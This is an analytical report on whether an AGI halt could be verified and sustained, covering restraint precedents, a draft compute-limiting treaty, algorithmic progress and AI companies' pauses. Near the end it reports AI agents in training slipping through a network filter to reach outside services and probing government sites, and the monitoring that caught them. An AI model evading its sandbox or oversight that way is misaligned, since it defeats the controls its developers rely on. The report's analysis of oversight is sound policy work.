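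The main weakness of these cases is that the people who held back might not have gained much by going ahead. An earlier vaccine would have been worth trillions to the world, but Pfizer could not have collected those trillions. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show people resisting strong temptation. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so they are probably harder to restrain.

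AGI should be easier to give up in another respect, because a disaster would kill its builders too. Grace observes that the whole world avoids eating sand without any treaty, because almost everyone knows it's a bad idea. If AI developers were as sure that AGI would kill them, good information would be enough to stop them. They aren't, so the unilateralist's curse still applies.

### Recombinant DNA

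In 1973 biologists showed how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Soon any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could do this. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments the group found most worrying, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumor viruses. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the group relied on the profession being small enough that colleagues, journals and funders would probably notice a violation.

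No one is known to have violated the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. It lasted about seven months, until some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced it with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and kept a few experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in 1976, but these bound only the institutions it funded. The next year, a team in San Francisco broke the guidelines by using a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the material and started again. The feared accidents didn't happen, the NIH relaxed its rules, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

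Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to a short pause and use it well, but weak evidence for a long halt. The moratorium lasted about as long as the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. It came before anyone had founded a company to sell the results, whereas AI companies would have to give up income they already depend on. The biologists could also learn how dangerous their work was from small, contained experiments. People who think we would get no second chance after building a superintelligence deny that such experiments can settle how dangerous AI is.

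### Nuclear weapons

Only a state, or an organization with a state's resources, has ever been able to build a nuclear weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear weapons. The first attempts at restraint mostly failed. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success at best. Soviet spies later infiltrated the American bomb project. After the war, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

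The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. It let five states keep the nuclear weapons they already had, while the other members promised never to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these other members don't divert material from power plants and laboratories to bombs.

Five years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the four nuclear powers might become 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). In 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* lists nine at the start of 2026. According to Maas, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs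 and then dismantled them.

These numbers overstate the treaty's effect. Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August. Many countries also decided against building nuclear weapons because the weapons were expensive or because an ally promised to protect them. Nobody knows how many more countries would have nuclear weapons without the treaty.

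The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not restrain every state. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons program, and inspectors learned its extent only after Iraq lost a war in 1991. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspections also depend on a government's continued consent. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, so they can't verify what has happened to its stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium. One Iranian enrichment plant has never been inspected, because the bombing began on the day inspectors were due to visit.

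Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are finding it harder to agree. Their 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, this time because the United States and Iran disagreed over criticism of Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Restraint has been much more effective at limiting the number of nuclear states than at limiting their arsenals. SIPRI estimates that the world has about 12,187 warheads and reports that all nine nuclear states strengthened their arsenals in 2025.

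### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. These weapons require far less equipment than nuclear ones, and dozens of states had the laboratories to make them by then. The United States had given up its own offensive program in 1969, which was easier because it already had nuclear weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

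The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons program. It hid much of this program inside Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make medicines, and the program as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but no proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

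The Soviet Union, a founding party to the Biological Weapons Convention, cheated on a huge scale for most of two decades, and the world found out from a defector. The convention did some good, since many countries stopped developing these weapons and no government now admits to wanting them. But it mainly restrained countries that were willing to comply. A large AI training run may be harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory.

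### Editing human embryos

The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it possible for many laboratories and fertility clinics to change the DNA of a human embryo and of any descendants. The organizers of an international summit in December 2015 called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. The Statement on Superintelligence sets much the same conditions for developing superintelligence. Many countries prohibited this use of gene editing, but no treaty covered it, and the main check was the ethics committee of the hospital or university involved.

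He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, got around this check with forged approval papers, according to the Chinese court that convicted him. In November 2018 he revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. Several American scientists had known about his plans without alerting the authorities. The court sentenced him to three years in prison.

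He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies is close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse. Many people could have done the experiment but judged it too risky. He Jiankui thought he was helping families affected by HIV, and he also stood to become famous. The norm against creating gene-edited babies survived because the harm was limited to three children, and no other scientist has publicly announced such a birth. The norm may face a harder test now that investors are funding research. The American startup Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study embryo editing.

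### Mirror life

Living things build their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids, which have right-handed mirror images. A mirror bacterium would have all its important molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and spread with few natural enemies. They thought making one was at least a decade away. They asked laboratories not to try to make one, and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some of the 38, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working toward mirror cells and gave up the goal.

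No inspectors enforce this request. Nobody is known to have ignored it, but that means little while nobody is able to build the organism.

Of the five cases, mirror bacteria have the most in common with the argument against AGI. The feared harm would spread by itself, a single release might be enough to cause it, and some of the people working toward the technology want to stop. But mirror bacteria are easy to give up, because chemists can make individual mirror molecules, which might become useful drugs, without making an organism. Supporters of a halt likewise expect specialized AI to supply many of AGI's benefits, but the companies building AGI don't agree that it would be an adequate substitute.

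### How AGI compares

The entries below are rough judgments, and those for the past cases describe the time when people tried to restrain the technology.

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Visibility | Capable groups | Could one violation be enough for disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High, but years away | Some | Low | Many laboratories | Feared at first, now thought unlikely |
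| Nuclear weapons | Little, apart from nuclear power | Very high | Fairly high | Dozens of states | For a city, yes |
| Biological weapons | Almost none | Uncertain | Low | Dozens of states | Possibly, if contagious |
| Embryo editing | Moderate | Little | Low until a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | No |
| Mirror bacteria | Little | Little | Low | None yet | Possibly |
| AGI | Enormous | Very high | High for data centers, low for ideas | About five companies | Yes, if it leads to a misaligned superintelligence |

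AGI has more commercial value than any technology restrained in the past, and about as much military value as nuclear weapons. No precedent combines the two. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AGI doesn't meet the first condition, because each step toward it produces something to sell, or the second, because several rival companies are developing it. But polls suggest that public dislike has grown since Maas wrote in 2022.

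The best reasons for optimism about restraining AGI are that few groups can develop it and that their data centers are large. In these respects AGI is more like nuclear weapons than gene editing. But Hatz lists important differences from nuclear weapons. A thief can copy a model's weights, which has no real nuclear equivalent. Private companies lead AI development. The bombing of Hiroshima convinced people that the danger was real, and AI has had no such event.

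Suppose that thirty states could build a nuclear weapon and that each, independently, had a 90% chance of keeping a promise not to. On average three would break it, and the chance that all of them complied would be only 4%. The treaty would still be a success, since it would have prevented most of the weapons. But if one violation could kill everyone, the same record would be a failure. Even with five parties instead of thirty, the chance that all complied would be 59%, which is still far too low. AI Impacts similarly argues that matching the success of nuclear power regulation might not be adequate for AI, because two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, while a single AI system may endanger the whole world.

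This objection is weaker against a slowdown than against a permanent ban, which has to hold forever to succeed. If each year of delay makes AGI safer, an agreement that breaks down after five years has still helped.

### Whether the successes are hand-picked

AI Impacts looks for cases in which people held back from a technology, so its collection is bound to make restraint look common and can't show how often people tried it and failed. Many of the successes may also have involved technologies that weren't worth much. The United States abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft partly because they cost too much. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found gasoline engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor.

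Maas replies that there is a bias in the other direction, because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the ones nobody built. When historians find an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked. In the early 1990s, DARPA, the American military's research agency, dropped a ten-year program to build "machines that think", but few people now count this as restraint. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, though many still need investigation.

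The record probably omits many cases, but that doesn't show whether the missing cases would make restraint look more or less achievable. People may have abandoned a project although it tempted them, or because it was a bad idea, and only a close look at those people can show which. A fairer test would list technologies when someone first proposes to restrain them, and record years later what happened. Mirror life is useful for such a test because people can write down their predictions now.

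The objection that restrained technologies had little value doesn't apply to every case. Nuclear weapons were among the most valuable things a government could own, yet most of the countries that considered building them decided not to. Nuclear power could have saved some countries billions of dollars a year. These examples refute the claim that nobody can restrain a valuable technology.

Past attempts to restrain a technology don't provide enough evidence to estimate the chance that a halt on AGI would hold. The cases are few and differ in almost every respect, and we can't observe what would have happened without the treaty or the inspectors. Biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, had no inspections, which might explain why the Soviet Union could hide so much of its germ program. But biological weapons are also easier to conceal, and five cases are too few to distinguish between these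 explanations.

Failed attempts can teach more specific lessons, because those who refused often recorded why. Hatz cites a study that uses the Baruch Plan to argue that rivals are unlikely to consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. If a halt left American companies with the best models and stopped everyone else from catching up, China could reject it for the same reason the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

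## Whether a halt could be verified, and for how long

Even if the United States and China both wanted a halt, neither would take the other's word that it had stopped. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, published in November 2025, with this distrust in mind. Most of the treaty is about chips, because inspectors can find and count them. But better methods keep reducing the number of chips a given capability requires.

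### What the draft treaty would require

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit called the Strict Threshold. That is about a five-hundredth of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025, including several well behind the frontier.

A developer planning a training run between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 would first have to show the treaty's technical staff the code, the training data and the estimated compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the staff could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the staff could exempt larger ones for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

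Scher and colleagues propose limiting the computing used to train a model. They would prefer to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, and by the end of training a dangerous model may already exist. They set the ban's threshold below the level of computing they thought dangerous in 2025, to leave some room for better methods, and describe all their numbers as guesses.

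A limit on training would be hard to enforce unless inspectors knew where the chips were. The treaty would therefore require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Companies would still own their chips and could keep using them remotely.

Each country would have 120 days to find and register its existing clusters. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though these will soon far outnumber the old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips. A hidden stock big enough to train a dangerous model could still train one after it had become a small share of the world's total.

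New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data center, where they would check that the owner was using it to run existing models and not to train new ones above the limits. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chip off.

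Finally, to keep AI from advancing on the legal chips, the treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or helps people train a model across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centers.

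### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of 16 chips makes sense only in combination with the limits on training. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. At 40% of that maximum, 16 H100s would perform about 6×10^15 operations a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit precision and 50% efficiency, which shortens these times to about a week and two years.

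So a small team with a legal number of chips could easily reach the level at which monitoring begins, but would need years of continuous training to break the ban. Training a model that needs 10^26 FLOP would take the team about 500 years. Larger clusters are much faster. This table assumes 40% efficiency and includes the date by which governments are expected to have registered clusters of each size, according to an appendix to the treaty.

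| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 10 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | Second year |

The largest clusters could break the ban fastest and are the hardest to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data center with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect great difficulty below 100. Their appendix contradicts the treaty's 120-day deadline for the smallest clusters. The discrepancy matters little at first, because those clusters would need so long to do anything forbidden.

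### How fast better methods lower the barrier

These times assume that algorithms do not improve. If algorithmic progress divides the computing needed for a capability by *r* each year, the requirement falls a hundredfold in ln 100 / ln *r* years. Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3, at which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 FLOP in 4.2 years.

Three is probably too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The next table shows how long a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP would take to come within reach of smaller and smaller groups.

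| Yearly reduction in computing | Until it takes 10^24 FLOP | Until 16 H100s can do it in a year | Until one H100 can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years | 8.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |

Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the improvement at about 3-fold a year, though it measures the cost of running models rather than training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75 for a similar figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of equally capable models and finds a median of about 10, but individual comparisons range from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. The figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic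 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is an average over capability levels with subjective weights. Researchers have little data because companies rarely disclose how much computing they used and capability tests stop being useful within a few years.

A small team might also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over about a decade, but for a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP the gain might be only 20-fold, less than chips improved over the same time. This is reassuring about hobbyists, but less so about a team with 16 H100s, which could reach 10^23 FLOP in six months. Epoch AI calculates from the same results that methods improved about 2.2-fold a year at that size. That figure is uncertain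 because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the estimate extrapolates from there.

Epoch AI also thinks most of the progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Much of this data is the output of stronger models. In one early case of distillation, the smaller model kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the computing. Without newer models to copy, small teams would probably improve more slowly during a halt than they do now.

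All of these dates are for capabilities already present in models that companies sell, and none of those models has taken control of the world from humans. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. If it took 10^28 FLOP with present methods, the dates would be two years later at Epoch AI's central rate and more than six years later at the lowest. The arithmetic shows that teams with 16 chips are not close to building a superintelligence today, but that this may not remain true throughout a ten-year halt.

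### What could help small teams sooner

Small teams can use a model without training one themselves. Nobody can recall published weights, so the treaty would let people keep using existing open-weight models and would only forbid further training of them beyond 10^23 FLOP. The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*, so one would just about fit on the largest unmonitored cluster the treaty would allow, which has 1.28 terabytes of chip memory.

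Open-weight models can already do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A halt would do nothing about that model, but it would prevent the release of a more dangerous successor, which is a good reason to halt before a catastrophic model is available for download.

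Developers are also learning to train one model across many separate sites. If they could do this efficiently with small clusters, they might be able to carry out an illegal training run using sites that were each legal. The treaty would count networked chips as a single cluster and restrict research into such methods. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments could also lower the limit on memory or cluster size, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. These measures would all require monitoring more people, and meanwhile companies and smaller groups continue to publish their methods.

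Better chips are less of a problem for the limit itself, because the treaty measures clusters by speed. Someone with chips twice as fast as the H100 could keep only eight. But speed understates how good new chips are at running models. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. More efficient chips also use less electricity, which makes a secret data center harder to spot.

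The most serious threat to the treaty is AI that does AI research. Scher and colleagues designed their checks for models that, as of August 2025, didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on training and leave people free to run existing models. Anthropic estimates that a year later Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development, which suggests this assumption is out of date. If existing models can do the forbidden research, inspectors would have to monitor what people use them for, which is much harder and much more intrusive.

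It is unclear how far such research could go without more chips. Epoch AI frames the dispute as one over how much progress additional research effort produces. If the returns are high enough, each improvement in AI leads to a bigger one and progress accelerates. If they are below that threshold, the process dies out. Existing estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Methods that only help in large training runs should slow progress, since researchers need many chips to test them, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, judges this effect to be small, based on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also lists a report by Phil Trammell, who thinks the difficulty of dividing work among millions of automated researchers could slow progress.

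A team with 16 chips could not run millions of automated researchers. The danger from automated research during a halt therefore comes mainly from secret projects with thousands of chips, which states would probably run.

### What inspectors could detect

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways governments could check on each other. They found that most would take years to develop, but letting inspectors into data centers could often make up for missing technology. The table compares the main methods. The entries on intrusiveness are rough judgments.

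| Method | What it detects | Readiness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Chips that someone bought but nobody declared | Usable now | Low, apart from business secrets |
| Inspections | The number of chips at a site, and whether they are on | Usable now | High for the site's owner |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Data centers with roughly 10,000 chips or more | Usable now | Low |
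| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location and perhaps what it is doing | Likely two to five years away | Low if they report only location |
| Interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Usable now | High for researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Violations of any kind that someone knows about | Usable now, with legal protection | Low |

Supply-chain records can show that chips are missing but not where they are. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy almost 100,000 H100s, enough to violate the training ban within an afternoon. But according to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so two governments could keep track of most of it.

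Power monitoring works only for large sites. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a data center with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city and needs transmission lines that satellites can see. Sixteen H100s use no more than a small apartment building. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell from a data center's power use whether it is training a model or running one if a state were determined to deceive them.

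Inspectors have better options once they are inside a data center. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run one. Inspectors could therefore connect groups of, say, 128 chips to the outside with cables too slow for training but fast enough to deliver answers to users. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to a company's code.

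A data center could also keep a log of everything its chips do. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the work to confirm that the log was accurate, then check whether the chips had enough unaccounted-for time to carry out a banned training run. Rerunning the work without exposing secrets would require a computing facility that both countries trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Chips that could report their location and computations would reduce the need for visits. A chip could prove roughly where it was by answering signals from servers in known places, since the delay in its reply depends on the distance. A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside each chip to check its computations, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop one version of this design in less than two years and then fit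 it to existing chips. Today's chips aren't secure enough for a government to rely on them to monitor a rival.

The methods complement each other. Satellites find large sites without anyone's cooperation, records give an estimate of how many chips are unaccounted for, and inspectors can tell what is happening at the sites they know about. A small secret cluster will probably be discovered only by luck or because someone who knows about it reveals it.

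### Checking that nobody does the research

Banned research is harder to detect than banned training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of the innovations had required fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The treaty would let anyone own twice that many without telling inspectors, and Scher knows of no method that could find every such cluster in the world. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need more chips to find out which ideas were worth using.

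Researchers are easier to track, at least for now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge amount of computing power. If a government recruited such people for a secret project, someone might notice that they had disappeared from public life.

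Scher lists 28 possible verification mechanisms and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be best at exposing secret projects. America's financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Interviews with researchers could also help, though their value depends on detecting lies, and scientists have not shown that polygraphs can do so reliably.

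For companies that have declared themselves, Scher favors automated checks. An AI could read a company's code and report only whether it contained forbidden research, so that no foreign inspector would need to see the rest. The inspectors would have to trust the AI to do this well and honestly. They could also examine every monitored training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret team that made a discovery on a few chips then couldn't use it in the large data centers without revealing itself.

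Making the research illegal might have more effect than any of these checks, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. The figure is also for human effort, and if AI can do the research, someone who breaks the law needs far fewer willing colleagues.

### Secret projects

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. A hidden project now needs both experts and chips. Once AI can replace the experts, the project will need only chips, leaving fewer people who might report it.

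The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites. When evidence points to such a site, the country where it is located must let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. As drafted, however, the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. The two countries most able to cheat could therefore each block inspections of their own territory. A refusal would at least arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites.

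Scher and colleagues don't claim that their system would catch everything, and they admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and racing. But the treaty could be useful without perfect detection. Even an undetected project should move more slowly, because it would have fewer chips and people than today's companies, and each person it recruited would add to the risk of exposure.

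### Science, privacy and secrecy

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as the only way to keep the other limits meaningful. They hope it can have little effect outside AI. Within AI, they expect it to be fairly broad, extending to teaching and publishing forbidden methods. It could also expand to other approaches if those looked likely to produce a superintelligence. They concede that their definition of AI may be too wide and needs refining to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

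Officials would also have to judge research before anyone knew where it would lead. Scher suggests that researchers submit their plans in advance, but admits that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict, so a cautious official would refuse too many plans. The closest American precedent is a law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The law has never been definitively tested in court, and the government dropped the case that might have settled whether it violates freedom of speech.

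The system would involve surveillance of some people. Governments could interview researchers, track where they work and monitor their work computers. Scher also considers requiring some of them to work in secure rooms without personal devices. These measures would affect thousands or tens of thousands of people, far fewer than under the universal monitoring that Bostrom imagined, but they would be oppressive for those people. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

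Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is a much greater threat to freedom than inspectors in data centers. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is persuasive to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but people who don't would be accepting surveillance in return for very little. It also doesn't make the new inspection powers safe. The safeguards Scher and colleagues suggest, such as narrow legal authority, openness and control by several countries, would depend on governments that might later want to weaken them.

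Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people. But much of a model's work is answering people's private questions, so inspectors who read that work would also see what those people asked. Automated filters that alert a human only when they find something suspicious would reduce this intrusion but not eliminate it.

Inspectors could also leak what they see. They would have access to valuable code and training data, which might include medical records or military secrets, and some of them would work for a rival government. The treaty would let them examine this material only under supervision, with a record of what they looked at, and would forbid them to take any of it away. Scher and colleagues still list leaks among the treaty's drawbacks. For sensitive sites such as military data centers, they would allow fewer foreign visitors and rely more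 on automated checks. They recognize that other countries might think this unfair. Inspections would then also be weakest where a government could most easily hide a project.

### How long a halt could last

Without limits on research, governments would have to keep tightening the treaty. If methods improved threefold a year, keeping the same margin of safety would mean lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. At Epoch AI's central estimate of the rate of improvement, the limit would fall below two in the first year. Soon afterward, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

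The draft is already out of date in this way. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 can match one that took more than 10^25 FLOP when Scher and colleagues published the draft. They would have to lower the Strict Threshold to about 10^23 FLOP to restore the margin they intended.

Limits on research could make a large difference. Suppose they cut research effort to a tenth, the less optimistic end of Scher's guess, and progress slowed in proportion. A tenfold yearly improvement would fall to about 26%, and the hundredfold drop from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would take 20 years instead of two. Starting from Epoch AI's upper figure of 50-fold a year, it would take 12 years. Progress might not slow that much, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas or have AI do the work. A single discovery could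 also use up several years of the margin at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought a sevenfold saving.

Some changes would permanently shorten any halt. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett of MIRI writes that the spread of chips would be difficult to undo, and that the discovery of better methods or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. A government that deleted such a model might be unable to prove it to a rival, because copies are easy to make and ordinary training produces many of them. Inspectors would then have to look for computers that could run the model, and a model that takes 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run.

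Barnett doesn't think anyone will know in advance when restraint is about to become impossible. He therefore wants governments to begin the inexpensive preparations now, such as locating chips, developing ways to monitor them and keeping the number of producers small. These measures would not commit anyone to a halt. They would also help with a slowdown, because checking that a rival is training slowly requires much the same information as checking that it has stopped.

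A longer halt would need more verification. Barnett thinks a halt of a few months might work without any limits on research, since methods would not have time to improve much. Inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centers, which they can already find. A halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues think may be necessary, would need nearly everything in their treaty, including the parts that are hardest to verify and restrict freedom the most.

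## What AI companies have done to slow down

No law or treaty yet requires AI companies to slow down, so any restraint has come from the companies themselves. Their actions are the best available evidence on whether competitors can hold back voluntarily.

AI companies did not slow down in 2023. No leading laboratory paused after the open letter that March, and Elon Musk, who had signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggested pausing only when a model failed a safety test. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and whenever a model failed, its developer would pause and the others would pause related work. The companies never set up such a scheme, though several wrote their own policies on when they would hold a model back.

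### OpenAI's pauses

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on a new model, Astra, under its Preparedness Framework. Tests had led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to Li (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on its own. It stopped any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also delayed the wider release, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the attack on Hugging Face as a second reason for caution. By then the company had also paused some training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous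 cyberattack* (2026).

The delay was short, and OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by September 11, five weeks after the first announcement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for the model left OpenAI short of computing power, and that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. At about the same time, Altman told his staff he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies. A pause in training frees chips for paying customers, so it would have cost OpenAI less then than at most other times, though this doesn't show that Altman was insincere.

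A longer stop followed a new incident. On September 20 an agent in training, whose task was to look up information, used a gap in the network filter to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's monitoring had improved since July, when it took the company about a week after the breach to learn that its own agents were responsible.

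OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped running them with access to tools. It kept ChatGPT and its other public products running. It also abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped, and planned to start a new one. The old run had already penalized this kind of escape, which suggests the penalty was not enough.

OpenAI announced the pause in training its latest models on September 25 and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to pause again as AI developed. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*). OpenAI announced the resumption on October 23, by which time it had barred internet access during frontier model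 training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

Eleven days is enough time to close a gap in a filter, but probably not enough to find out why agents look for gaps. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was confident enough to resume.

### Anthropic's plan and its delay

OpenAI paused in response to particular dangers. In his essay of September 12, Amodei wanted slower progress even when nothing had just gone wrong. His plan has three steps:

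1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outsiders, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in a similar way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
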